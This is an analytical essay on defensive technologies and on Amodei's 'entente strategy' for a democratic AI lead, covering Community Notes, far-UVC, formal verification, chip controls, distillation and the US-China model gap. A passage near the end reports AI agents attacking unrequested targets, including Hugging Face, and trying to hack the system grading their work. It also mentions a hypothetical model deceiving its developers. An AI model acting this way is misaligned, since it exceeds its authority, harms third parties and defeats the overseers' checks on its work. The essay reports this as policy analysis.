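Community Notes fits the original idea better. It began in January 2021 as a pilot project called Birdwatch on Twitter (now X). X shows a correction to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other approve it.

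The scoring model enforces this partly by penalizing large values, more heavily for a note's helpfulness score than for its political position. When ten people who usually vote together approve of a note, the model can therefore fit their votes with a smaller penalty by giving the note a position close to theirs, and its helpfulness score stays low.

Two large studies suggest that the notes work once people can see them. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, a 2024 paper, compares reposts of posts that displayed notes with those of similar posts that had none. Each comparison post is given a hypothetical display time, taken from its counterpart, so that the timelines line up. Displaying a note cut later reposts by 62 percent on average. The reduction was 38.6 percent within the first hour and reached 68.2 percent within the first 12 hours.

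*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) compares each post that displayed a note with a synthetic control, a stand-in built by blending posts that never received a helpful note. The noted posts had about 259 fewer reposts each than their stand-ins, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 232 to 285.

Posts that attract good notes may differ from other posts to begin with. For example, they may be more plainly false, and people might have lost interest in them anyway. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only stand-ins whose notes had scored fairly well without being displayed. The estimates stayed between 254 and 262 across the three cutoffs they tried. This addresses much of the concern, but an unmeasured difference could remain because nobody assigned the notes at random.

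The larger weakness is delay, because false posts often spread fastest in their first hours and both estimates cover only what happens after a note appears. If a post gets 80 percent of its reposts before the note arrives, cutting the rest by 62 percent lowers the total by only about 12 percent. In *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2024), Chuai, Tian and colleagues studied the whole platform and found no significant reduction in engagement with misleading posts, which they suspected was because the notes came too late.

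AI could shorten the delay by writing notes faster. On X, a contributor with a good record can now flag a post and have a language model draft the correction. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes the steps. The model reads the post, the comments and any existing notes, checks sources, and writes a draft. Automatic filters remove spam and drafts that look inaccurate. People then rate the note and suggest changes, and the scoring model produces a result only after at least five ratings.

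In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), researchers entered their own AI writer into the system. Raters found 13 percent of its notes helpful enough to display, compared with 18 percent of notes by people. Yet the AI writer had a higher success rate than about 85 percent of individual human writers, because a minority of skilled people write many of the successful notes and most writers rarely succeed. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI because it submitted its notes later, so they received fewer ratings, and the scoring model gives such notes lower scores.

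This defense now operates on a large scale, and Meta has adopted a version of it. Its effect on power is mixed. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) stresses that people still decide which notes appear, whether a person or an AI wrote them. However, it cites a headline from the publication Indicator that attributes half of X's notes to eight AI bots. Raters can reject a bad note, but they can only choose among the notes that have been drafted. X also owns the system and could change the scoring rules at any time.

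### Cleaner indoor air

Air cleaning is the biological defense that fits d/acc most neatly, because a school or a family can install a filter without asking anyone.

Far-ultraviolet light, or far-UVC, is the more ambitious version. Ordinary germicidal lamps can burn skin and eyes, so people have to mount them where the light won't reach anyone. Far-UVC has a shorter wavelength, around 222 nanometers, and the outermost layers of skin absorb most of it. A far-UVC lamp could therefore shine into an occupied room and kill microbes in the air between two people talking.

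In a sealed chamber the effect is very large. Eadie and colleagues reported the test in *Far-UVC (222 nm) Efficiently Inactivates an Airborne Pathogen in a Room-Sized Chamber* (2022). They released a steady supply of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* into a chamber whose ventilation replaced the air three times an hour. Five lamps then did as much as another 184 air changes an hour. When the supply is steady, the amount left in the air is inversely proportional to the rate of removal:

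share remaining = 3 / (3 + 184) ≈ 1.6 percent

At that rate an average microbe stays infectious for about 20 seconds, instead of 20 minutes with ventilation alone. Buterin's hope of clearing a virus from a room in about a minute is therefore physically reasonable, at least for microbes as vulnerable as this one.

Reducing airborne microbes in a sealed chamber may not reduce illness in occupied buildings. Shoubridge and colleagues tested ultraviolet appliances in shared areas of four Australian care homes, in a randomized trial reported in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care for Older Adults* (2025). They compared periods with and without the appliances. Respiratory infections were 9 percent lower with the appliances, a difference that could be due to chance. A secondary analysis of weekly infections found a statistically significant reduction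 of about 12 percent.

The trial did not test far-UVC lamps shining into every room, so it doesn't show how well they would work. Residents could still catch an infection in a bedroom or from a carer leaning over them. But the trial is a reason not to treat the chamber result as a forecast. Containing Buterin's worst case, a virus that each patient passes to 18 others, would take a far larger effect than 12 percent.

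Some basic questions about far-UVC remain open. Laboratory machines usually spray microbes in a simple liquid, while a sick person breathes out droplets of saliva and mucus that might shield a virus from the light. The nonprofit Blueprint Biosecurity awarded about $1 million to two teams to test the lamps on real human aerosols, as UNMC's *Josh Santarpia, PhD, announced as EXHALE award recipient* (2025) reports. The Nebraska team will use influenza and the virus that causes Covid. Longview, a philanthropic adviser, lists questions about whether the light irritates people's eyes and how quickly any discomfort passes. The answers matter for regulation because a strict exposure limit would make the lamps weaker. Open Philanthropy has also funded related work, including $754,525 for a far-UVC study at the University of Pretoria.

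Lamps and filters are defensive technologies that don't rely on AI, so they provide little evidence about whether powerful AI can build defenses before someone uses it to attack. They also haven't been widely adopted, although millions of people saw the need for clean air during the pandemic. Most people spend their days in buildings that someone else owns, so a landlord or employer would often decide whether to install the equipment.

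### Cheaper proofs about software

AI now does much more of the work in formal verification, the method of mathematical proof applied to the seL4 kernel. Few people used it before because it took so much labor. The original seL4 project took about 20 person-years for roughly 8,700 lines of code, or about half a working day per line.

Most of that effort went into writing the proof, and AI can do a growing share of it. A developer specifies what the program must do, and a language model writes the code and a proof that the code meets the specification. A separate proof checker then accepts the proof or returns an error, in which case the model tries again. A sound checker will reject a false proof even if the model makes mistakes or is malicious, so formal verification is unusually well suited to work by AI systems that people don't fully trust.

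*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured how often existing language models could produce verified programs from a set of 12,504 specifications. They succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, a language in which automatic tools fill in many steps of the proof. The success rate was 44 percent in Verus, which checks Rust programs, and 27 percent in Lean, where the model usually has to spell out more of the argument. On an easier task, completing proofs in Dafny for code that already exists, success rose from 68 to 96 percent within a year. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures are better evidence of how quickly verified code is becoming easier to produce than of what AI can do now.

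Most benchmark programs are small, while an operating system has many parts that depend on one another. A person still has to decide what to prove. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. For a hospital's record system, getting the requirements right could take longer than proving that the software meets them.

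Ethereum may become an important test, because an error in its software can let a thief take money that nobody can recover. The Block's *It's really not just a blockchain anymore* (2026) reports Buterin's view that an upgrade planned for 2027 will probably be the last "normal" one before formal verification and other deep changes take over. These changes are still only planned, and a network whose founder promotes d/acc is an easier place to start than a water company with old equipment and few programmers.

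Proofs help spread power because anyone with an ordinary computer and a free proof checker can confirm a published proof without trusting the company whose AI wrote it. A small firm could also get a level of assurance that once required a specialist laboratory. Producing the proofs may still depend on a few AI companies.

### Did anyone change the order?

Testing d/acc's claim about timing requires comparing when a defense arrived with when it would have arrived without the extra push, and doing the same for the matching threat. None of the three cases includes this comparison. Twitter built Community Notes for its own reasons, and AI companies would probably have taught their models to write proofs anyway, because mathematics is a good test of reasoning.

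There is a stronger case that Balvi sped up work on defenses. Buterin set up the fund to move money quickly to Covid projects that institutions and companies tend to overlook, according to the UConn Foundation's *UConn Indoor Air Quality Initiative, Funded Through Cryptocurrency, Works to Protect Schools*, which describes a $300,000 grant for air quality in schools. Overlooked projects are the least likely to happen without help. But funding research on ultraviolet light does not put lamps in buildings or change how fast biological threats develop.

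The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so the commercial success that funds its defensive work also speeds up the technology that this work is meant to guard against. An increase in defensive work therefore does not prove that defenses are improving relative to the threats.

SecureBio's grant may provide better evidence because it has a baseline and a deadline. SecureBio takes fourteen days to get from a sample to a usable result, and aims to cut that to three within a year. If infections double every three days, about one-thirteenth as many people would be infected when an alarm is raised eleven days sooner. An AI system already helps analyze suspicious genetic sequences, but SecureBio expects most of the gain to come from faster transport, automated laboratory work and better use of computers. Its laboratory could already process more than 80 samples a week but has run well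 below that because supplies are expensive, so more funding might speed up detection.

In SecureBio's tests, leading AI models already score higher than every human expert it has tested in that expert's field. These scores don't show that an amateur could make a pathogen with an AI model's help, but they suggest that some of the knowledge an attacker would need is becoming available while detection still takes two weeks. SecureBio says a system large enough to protect a whole country would need significantly more money and effort than this grant provides.

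## How is a coalition of democracies supposed to use a lead in AI?

Vitalik Buterin wants to spread defensive technology so widely that nobody can dominate anyone else. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, instead proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in AI, use it to achieve military superiority, and then offer the benefits of AI to countries that take its side. He called this the "entente strategy" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*.

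Most of the essay is hopeful. Amodei thought AI could defeat most diseases and help poor countries grow, but he saw no strong reason to think it would favor peace or democracy in the same way. Dictators, unlike diseases, can use AI themselves, and better propaganda and surveillance would be especially useful to them. He also recalled that American policymakers had wrongly expected free trade to liberalize China. He concluded that democracies need to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives.

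Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work on its own for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

### From a lead to a bargain

The coalition would first secure its own supply of AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and block or delay its adversaries' access to both. Democracies are well placed to do this because factories in Taiwan make most of the world's most advanced chips, using machines that only one Dutch company can build.

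Denying chips helps only if computing power is what a rival lacks. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, a 2024 Hoover Institution report, warned that Chinese developers already had some of the best open-weight models. It suggested that skill was widespread and computing power might be what mattered, but that China's weakness in computing power was probably temporary.

The coalition would quickly increase the computing power it used to train stronger models while its adversaries did not have enough chips. Amodei wanted a clear advantage but thought even a temporary one could be enough.

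The coalition would then use its AI to gain what Amodei calls "robust military superiority". His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) describes a virtual country of 100 million geniuses, in which 10 million could work on military strategy, another 10 million on weapons research, and as many again on making drones or analyzing intelligence. He thought a nation three years behind might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing US Marines from the Second World War.

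That comparison assumes new designs reach the battlefield quickly. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), a critique of racing to build superintelligence, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the first state to build it would gain a decisive advantage only if its military power grew very fast. If the gains came gradually, other states could build similar systems and keep up.

The coalition would use its superiority as a stick and a share in the benefits of AI as a carrot. It would offer a poor country outside both blocs new medicines, better crops and faster growth in return for supporting its efforts to promote democracy. The offer could be very tempting, since Amodei's "dream scenario" for developing countries is growth of 20 percent a year, which would make an economy about six times as large in a decade.

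As more countries accepted the bargain, the coalition's worst adversaries would become more isolated. Eventually they would be better off accepting it too. They would stop competing with the democracies, and in return they would receive the benefits and avoid a war with a stronger opponent.

The coalition would also try to change politics inside autocracies. Amodei hoped that democracies could supply information and AI services that dictators could not block. He imagined everyone carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped bring down the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević, to advise them on resisting their government.

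### The name and the precedents

Amodei took the name from a paper that his essay said RAND, an American research organization that advises the government on defense, would publish. RAND does not appear to have published a paper under that title, so Amodei's essays are the main public account of the plan.

*Entente* is French for an understanding. Britain and France reached one in 1904, and Britain settled its differences with Russia in 1907. Their shared rivalry with Germany held the three together more than a common form of government did, since Russia was an autocracy. German leaders complained of being encircled.

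In RAND's later report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), Pavel, Ke and colleagues describe eight possible futures, which they revised after 26 interviews. In one, several countries develop the technology and a coalition of democracies leads. In another, called "The New '90s", development is centralized and strengthens the United States. Amodei hopes for both a coalition and a return to the 1990s, but the two may conflict. If all the strongest models ran in American data centers, the other coalition members would depend on the goodwill of whoever was US president.

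Amodei cites Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower announced in 1953, as one precedent. Under that program, the United States helped other countries use nuclear energy for research and power while keeping its own weapons. The entente would likewise share the civilian benefits of AI while keeping the military advantage.

The nuclear program also shows how hard it is to share only the peaceful uses of a technology. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, with a Canadian reactor and American heavy water, both supplied for peaceful purposes. An AI model that can design medicines may be able to design weapons too. The coalition would have more control than a reactor supplier, because it could run the AI in its own data centers and cut off a customer who misused it. But that control would also let it push its customers around.

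The other precedent is the end of the Cold War. Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union broke up and the United States no longer had an equal. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama had suggested that liberal democracy was the final form of government, and Amodei thinks a lasting lead in AI could make that true. But the West had less power in 1991 than this plan might give it. Russia kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so nobody could safely attack it, and the Soviet system fell largely because of internal pressures.

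### Why Amodei wants more than a balance of power

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), an essay about the risks of AI, Amodei put more weight on being first than he had in 2024. He had then expected AI to help build better AI, but with a smaller effect than people might imagine. Now he feared a "runaway advantage", in which each generation of AI designs the next and the leader keeps pulling further ahead. Buterin had worried about the same thing when he considered whether the second-strongest AI could protect people from the strongest.

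Amodei cites this fear to argue that better defenses would not be enough. People might counter drones with drones and hacking with better security, but he thinks these defenses would work only if the defenders had AI about as powerful as the attackers'. He makes a partial exception for cybersecurity, where he sees some hope that defenders could keep up if they invest enough. He expects less from biological defenses, because a virus spreads by itself while people have to organize detection and vaccination.

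He did not want to rely on nuclear deterrence either. Powerful AI might locate submarines carrying nuclear missiles, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or disable the satellites that detect a launch. He wasn't sure any of this was possible, but he thought the stakes were too high to rule it out.

He would not be satisfied even with a stable balance of power, in which several countries had equally strong AI and none could conquer the others. Each could still repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI to defend themselves. Like Buterin, he feared that AI would free dictators from relying on soldiers who might refuse an order.

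These arguments led him to oppose chip sales to China more firmly. He thought China was several years behind the United States in mass-producing advanced chips and that someone would very likely build powerful AI within those years, so selling it chips in that period would help it at the worst possible time. He compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the missile casings.

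### What democracies may not do

Amodei also worried more openly about the democracies. He ranked them as the second greatest threat, after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of both undemocratic countries with large data centers and AI companies such as his own. He compared democracies armed with AI to an immune system, which the body needs but which can also attack it.

His rule is that democracies should use AI for national defense in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". Under this rule he would forbid mass surveillance at home and mass propaganda altogether. As an example of surveillance that existing law might not stop, he said the US government could probably record everything people say on street corners without violating the Constitution. In the past nobody could have gone through so many recordings, but AI could transcribe them all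 and work out which citizens were loyal.

Autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy are harder cases, because democracies have good reasons to use both. Amodei would allow them under close oversight. He mainly fears that a handful of people could command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. Anthropic and the Pentagon were soon in a dispute centered on limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

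The rule protects citizens of democracies more than people outside them. In the same essay, Amodei wants democratic intelligence services to use AI "to disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". But he also proposes an international taboo on the worst abuses, and suggests treating mass surveillance with powerful AI and some offensive uses of autonomous weapons as crimes against humanity. Such a taboo would protect foreigners too, if the coalition accepted it for its own forces.

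### Terms of membership

By June 2026 Amodei had proposed a more detailed plan for the coalition in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would defend each other with AI, which would mean producing enough drones, cyber defenses and secure computing power, and sharing intelligence. They would also agree on safety rules for AI, and could approve new medicines together so that patients got them sooner.

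Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those Amodei recommends for the United States. A court or legal panel might hold an off switch for autonomous weapons, and the police could not use these weapons at all. The government could no longer buy personal data from companies and analyze it in bulk. Anyone facing legal action by the government would have a right to AI advice at least as good as the government's.

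In 2024, Amodei asked countries joining the coalition to support a strategy for promoting democracy. His later version of the coalition would start with democracies but gradually admit less like-minded countries that met its standards. A monarchy might conceivably qualify if it gave up AI surveillance and accepted the other safeguards. Amodei says every member would keep full authority over its own affairs, which is hard to reconcile with rules about how it may police its citizens.

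His view of speed had also changed. Scaling quickly was part of the original plan, but he did not list it among the coalition's goals in June. He now wanted independent testers to examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Governments could block a model that failed. If testing delayed a model by three months, its developer would lose up to three months of its lead, unless its rivals were delayed too.

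Jordan Ryan objects in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026) that these dangers, such as an engineered disease, would threaten people whether or not their governments had joined the coalition. Ryan also takes a different lesson from the nuclear age, when rivals as well as friends joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted international inspections. Poor countries appear in Amodei's plan mainly as recipients of benefits, although many are among the most exposed to biological and cyber attacks. Ryan would give them a central part in writing the standards.

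### Aschenbrenner's government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar case in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), four months before Amodei's first essay. In a passage that Katzke and Futerman quote, he expected superintelligence to give its owners a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". He wanted the United States and its democratic allies to build it first and then offer its peaceful benefits to other countries.

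Aschenbrenner explained more fully why a lead could make AI safer. A country that is far ahead can use some of its lead to solve safety problems. With a two-year lead, for example, it could stop for six months to fix a model that kept deceiving its developers and still be well ahead. If it led by only two months, it would have to choose between fixing the model and staying in front.

The two men differ most over who should be in charge. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take over the effort by about 2027 or 2028, in something like the Manhattan Project. AI companies would work with the government much as defense contractors do, and the leading researchers would move to a secure site. He thought superintelligence was too dangerous to leave to a startup, and that a startup would struggle to keep its secrets from foreign spies.

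In Amodei's plan, private companies would keep building the models and work closely with democratic governments. Amodei worries that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI, so he wants checks on both. A company might refuse an illegal government order, and the government could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Aschenbrenner's project would lose the company's check on the government. However, voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Amodei also has a personal stake in his plan because it keeps his company, Anthropic, independent.

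### Defense by means of superiority

The entente strategy aims to protect democracies from autocracies armed with powerful AI. The Hoover report asked what would happen if powerful enemies used AI to take America and its friends by surprise. Few people in a democracy would object to preparing for that. The strategy pursues this defensive aim by offensive means: military superiority, the denial of chips, and steady pressure on governments that stay outside the coalition.

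If defending were about as easy as attacking, democracies would be safe with AI roughly as good as their rivals'. Amodei gives two reasons for seeking superiority instead. The first is self-defense, since a runaway advantage would make equality unstable, and a coalition that aimed only to match its rivals might lose. The second is that a balance of power would leave people under dictatorships without protection. That may be a good reason to want superiority, but it gives the coalition an aim that China's government would correctly see as hostile to its rule.

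Even if the coalition dropped the second aim, its rivals would struggle to tell. They can see that an army digging trenches is preparing to defend, because trenches don't help it advance. But they can't tell from outside whether the AI in a data center is repairing software or planning an invasion, and its owner could switch from one to the other in an afternoon. They also can't tell whether a ban on chip sales is meant to prevent a dictatorship from spreading or to make a country easier to defeat.

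Nuclear weapons make the problem more serious. Katzke and Futerman point out that a nuclear power stays safe because it can retaliate after an attack. If American AI might take that ability away, China and Russia would have reason to see the project as a threat to their survival. One of them might attack data centers or chip factories before the project was finished, and gamble that the war would stay limited. Amodei listed ways AI might defeat nuclear deterrence as a warning about autocracies, but a Chinese general could read the list as a description of what American AI might do to China.

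Katzke and Futerman think a state could race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, never found out about the project, or believed they could win. The first two conditions are unlikely when an AI company's chief executive publishes the plan and the data centers are enormous. The third requires a close race, but Amodei wants a clear advantage.

The phrase "eternal 1991" is unlikely to appeal to China's leaders, for whom 1991 was the year another ruling communist party lost power and its country fell apart. The physicist Max Tegmark, who calls the entente a suicide race in *The Hopium Wars*, reports that some people privately refer to the strategy as "hegemony" or "crush China".

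The bargain at the end of the plan has the same problem of trust. An adversary that stopped competing would depend on the coalition to keep sharing the benefits, and would no longer have AI strong enough to force the coalition to do so. A promise by today's leaders would not bind whoever won the next election. The adversary might therefore prefer to keep competing even if the bargain's terms were better.

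Supporters of the entente reply that holding back would be worse, because an autocracy that did not hold back could gain military superiority and its government might last forever. Voters and courts can at least restrain a democracy that abuses its power. Amodei wrote that he supports arming democracies because "I simply don't think there is any other way". He doubts most kinds of international cooperation on AI, but thinks some might be possible on biological weapons, since even dictators don't want terrorists to start a plague.

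This reply is strongest if one side or the other is bound to dominate. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), by RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller, doesn't assume that. It recommends that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster however AI develops, without trying to win the race or slow it down. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces. If Amodei is right about a runaway advantage, a country that only tried to ride out the race could find its preparations useless against the winner. Resilience at home would also do little for people living under a dictatorship.

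## Can such a coalition gain a lead and use it safely?

The entente strategy assumes that democracies can gain and keep a lead in AI, and that the lead will give them time to make their own AI safe. The United States leads by several months in the quality of its best models and by about nine to one in computing power. But the lead in models is shorter than the extra year or two of safety work that Amodei now says could greatly reduce the danger.

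### How far ahead are American models?

The clearest public estimate comes from the research organization Epoch AI, whose Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into one scale. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

Comparing the release dates of models with similar scores gives the gap in time. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3.2 model on December 1, 2025. It scored 144.6, almost the same as the 144.9 scored by OpenAI's o4-mini, which was released in April of that year, so by this measure DeepSeek was about seven and a half months behind. In Epoch's figures from 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gaps ranged from four to 14 months.

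These numbers are rough. The margin of error on DeepSeek's score runs from 141 to 147, which equals about five months of progress at the rate the best models were improving, about 15 points a year. The estimated gap also depends on which models one compares, as the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Companies release models every few months, so a new Chinese model seldom has an American counterpart with exactly the same score. Comparing it with the next American model up makes the gap look too short, while using the next one down makes it look too long. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's models and measure the distance between the lines.

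Epoch AI's 2026 comparison of open-weight and closed models is a rough guide to the national gap, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. These models have trailed by only four months on average since January, but the gap in ability is still eight points. At the earlier pace of 15 points a year, a seven-month gap was worth about nine points. The gap in ability has therefore hardly changed, and the gap in time has shrunk mainly because the frontier is moving faster. As progress speeds up, the same advantage in ability gives the leader fewer months for safety work.

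Other estimates give the gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, reports Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6 percent for June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. Stanford's 2026 AI Index had already put the gap at 2.7 percent, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 percent. A gap of a few points can still mean a large difference in error rates. A model that answers 94 percent of questions correctly makes twice as many mistakes as one that answers 97 percent correctly.

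The gap also varies by skill, and it is wide in hacking, which matters to armies. In July 2026, British and American government testers examined the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one of their tests, which gives a model a known software flaw and checks whether it can build a complete working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for top American models, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

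Even a large lead in hacking falls short of the military superiority that the entente needs. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage in a model becomes domination, and why it should outweigh factories, energy, minerals and logistics. China is strong in several of these. Amodei would reply that AI will soon improve all of them, but nobody has been able to test his forecast of how soon.

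### What have chip controls done?

America's lead over China in computing power is much larger. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at about nine to one, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at ten to one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave American and Chinese shares of 77 and 12 percent, or roughly six to one.

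The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and China has struggled to replace them. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC gets fewer usable chips from each batch than its Taiwanese rival TSMC, and its chips perform worse. To catch up fully, China would need its own version of the Dutch chipmaking machines that TSMC uses. The project expects 2027 and 2028 to be the decisive years for AI. It expects that SMIC will still be behind then and that China will probably rely on some smuggled chips.

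A nine-to-one advantage in chips has produced a lead of only a few months because, according to RAND, American companies use only a fraction of their computing power to train their best models. A country with far fewer chips can concentrate enough of them to train one very good model, but it then has too few left to run that model for millions of customers or to try many research ideas at once. That shortage suits the entente strategy fairly well, since Amodei's "country of geniuses" requires running millions of copies of a model at the same time.

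Scarce computing power has also pushed Chinese companies to use it more efficiently. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* that federal agencies accuse them of copying from American models, but analysts say copying isn't the only reason the gap is narrowing. In November 2026 the Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Z.AI says a new design lets it match models with two or three trillion.

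For years Chinese companies got around the controls by renting American chips in data centers outside China, which involved no import. Since November 19, 2026, a US Commerce Department rule has required licenses when such data centers supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports some early effects, citing unnamed people familiar with the companies. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months and expects that to become a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.AI had hoped to finish a model with about three trillion parameters by the end of the year, but the rule could push the launch into 2027. Some Asian data centers have begun looking for American customers to replace the Chinese ones.

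These expectations date from the rule's first week, so it is too early to say how much the rule will widen the gap. If Moonshot is right, the rule would have the largest visible effect of any chip control so far on the timing of Chinese models. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* treats the rule as a serious threat to those firms.

There are two reasons to doubt that the lead will last. The first is that China has many strong developers. The United States has three leading companies, while Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese ones that take turns leading. If Moonshot has a setback, the others can carry on, although they all need chips. The second reason is historical. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticizes a belief in Washington that America can permanently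 "lock in" its advantage. Supporters of the entente can reply that the lead only has to last through the decisive years, but Amodei's "eternal 1991" would need it to last much longer.

China's Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, opposes exclusive groups that keep other countries from developing AI and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply chain. An entente that denies chips to its adversaries is such a group, and denying the chips is such a measure. China Daily, a state newspaper, attributes the narrowing gap to a growing group of Chinese developers, starting with DeepSeek.

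### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer might send an American model a million programming problems, collect the worked solutions, and train its own model to produce similar ones. This is much cheaper than discovering how to get such solutions, and the developer doesn't have to steal the American model itself.

In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models to build competitors, and they have made distillation harder. Reuters (November 2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, reports that Chinese officials defended distillation in July talks as a standard technique. Developers everywhere do use it, often on their own models, but the American complaint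 is that the Chinese companies did it without permission and on a large scale.

An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Z.AI's delay is some evidence for the American view. One of The Business Times' sources blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, before the chip rule had any effect. But Z.AI released a strong smaller model the same month.

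In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer separate what Chinese companies can do with their own chips, people and data from what they derive from the United States, including through smuggled chips, spying and distillation. If Chinese progress mostly depends on the United States, it will slow down when American progress does, because there will be fewer new American models to learn from. If it is mostly homegrown, China will catch up during an American slowdown. The measured gap is the same in both cases, so a government can't use the seven-month estimate to work out how long it could safely wait.

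### Tegmark's suicide race

Max Tegmark argued in October 2024 that an American lead would not help even if it lasted, because it makes no difference which country builds a system that nobody can control. He called the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) a suicide race, in which everyone loses if anyone finishes, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. He thought this because developers were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it.

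He proposed that countries instead develop "tool AI", meaning controllable systems that serve particular purposes, and require developers to meet safety standards. Each superpower would stop its own companies from building anything uncontrollable, for the same reason it would stop them from releasing a plague. In principle this needs very little trust, because a government that expects to lose control of a machine has no reason to build it, even if its rival is building one.

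Tegmark's proposal works if both governments are convinced that control will fail. This is its weak point, because experts disagree about that. If China's leaders think they have a 70 percent chance of keeping control and expect the Americans to go ahead regardless, they might well prefer to take the gamble themselves.

Leopold Aschenbrenner had addressed this objection a few months earlier in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He agreed that a race could be disastrous but thought a close race was the most dangerous kind, because each side would abandon caution for fear of being overtaken. On this view, Tegmark is right about what developers know today, but a comfortable lead would give them time to learn more.

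Amodei replies that safe development is possible, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But he has moved a long way toward Tegmark's position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), he called on developers to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up AI development, and progress had become drastically faster since about that summer. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the system that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

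In 2023, he thought a slowdown made little sense because models were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling powerful AI. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so a slowdown would give them time for useful work. Under his plan, outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, companies in democracies would agree on limits, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still wanted to keep the chip controls and rejected a halt, partly because a halt might let an authoritarian state build powerful AI first.

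An agreement with China looks more plausible than it did in 2024. Both governments have expressed concern about the risks of AI, as ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports, and have set up a hotline for reporting incidents. Anthropic argues that China is most likely to cooperate on safety if America defends its lead in computing power. A government may negotiate more readily when it is losing, but it may also conclude that its opponent wants to win and is using safety as an excuse. Anthropic is a less persuasive messenger because it competes with Chinese companies.

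### Paying for safety with computing power

The biggest problem for the claim that a lead provides safety is that the United States leads China by only four to seven months. If it paused for a year and China did not slow down, it would fall behind.

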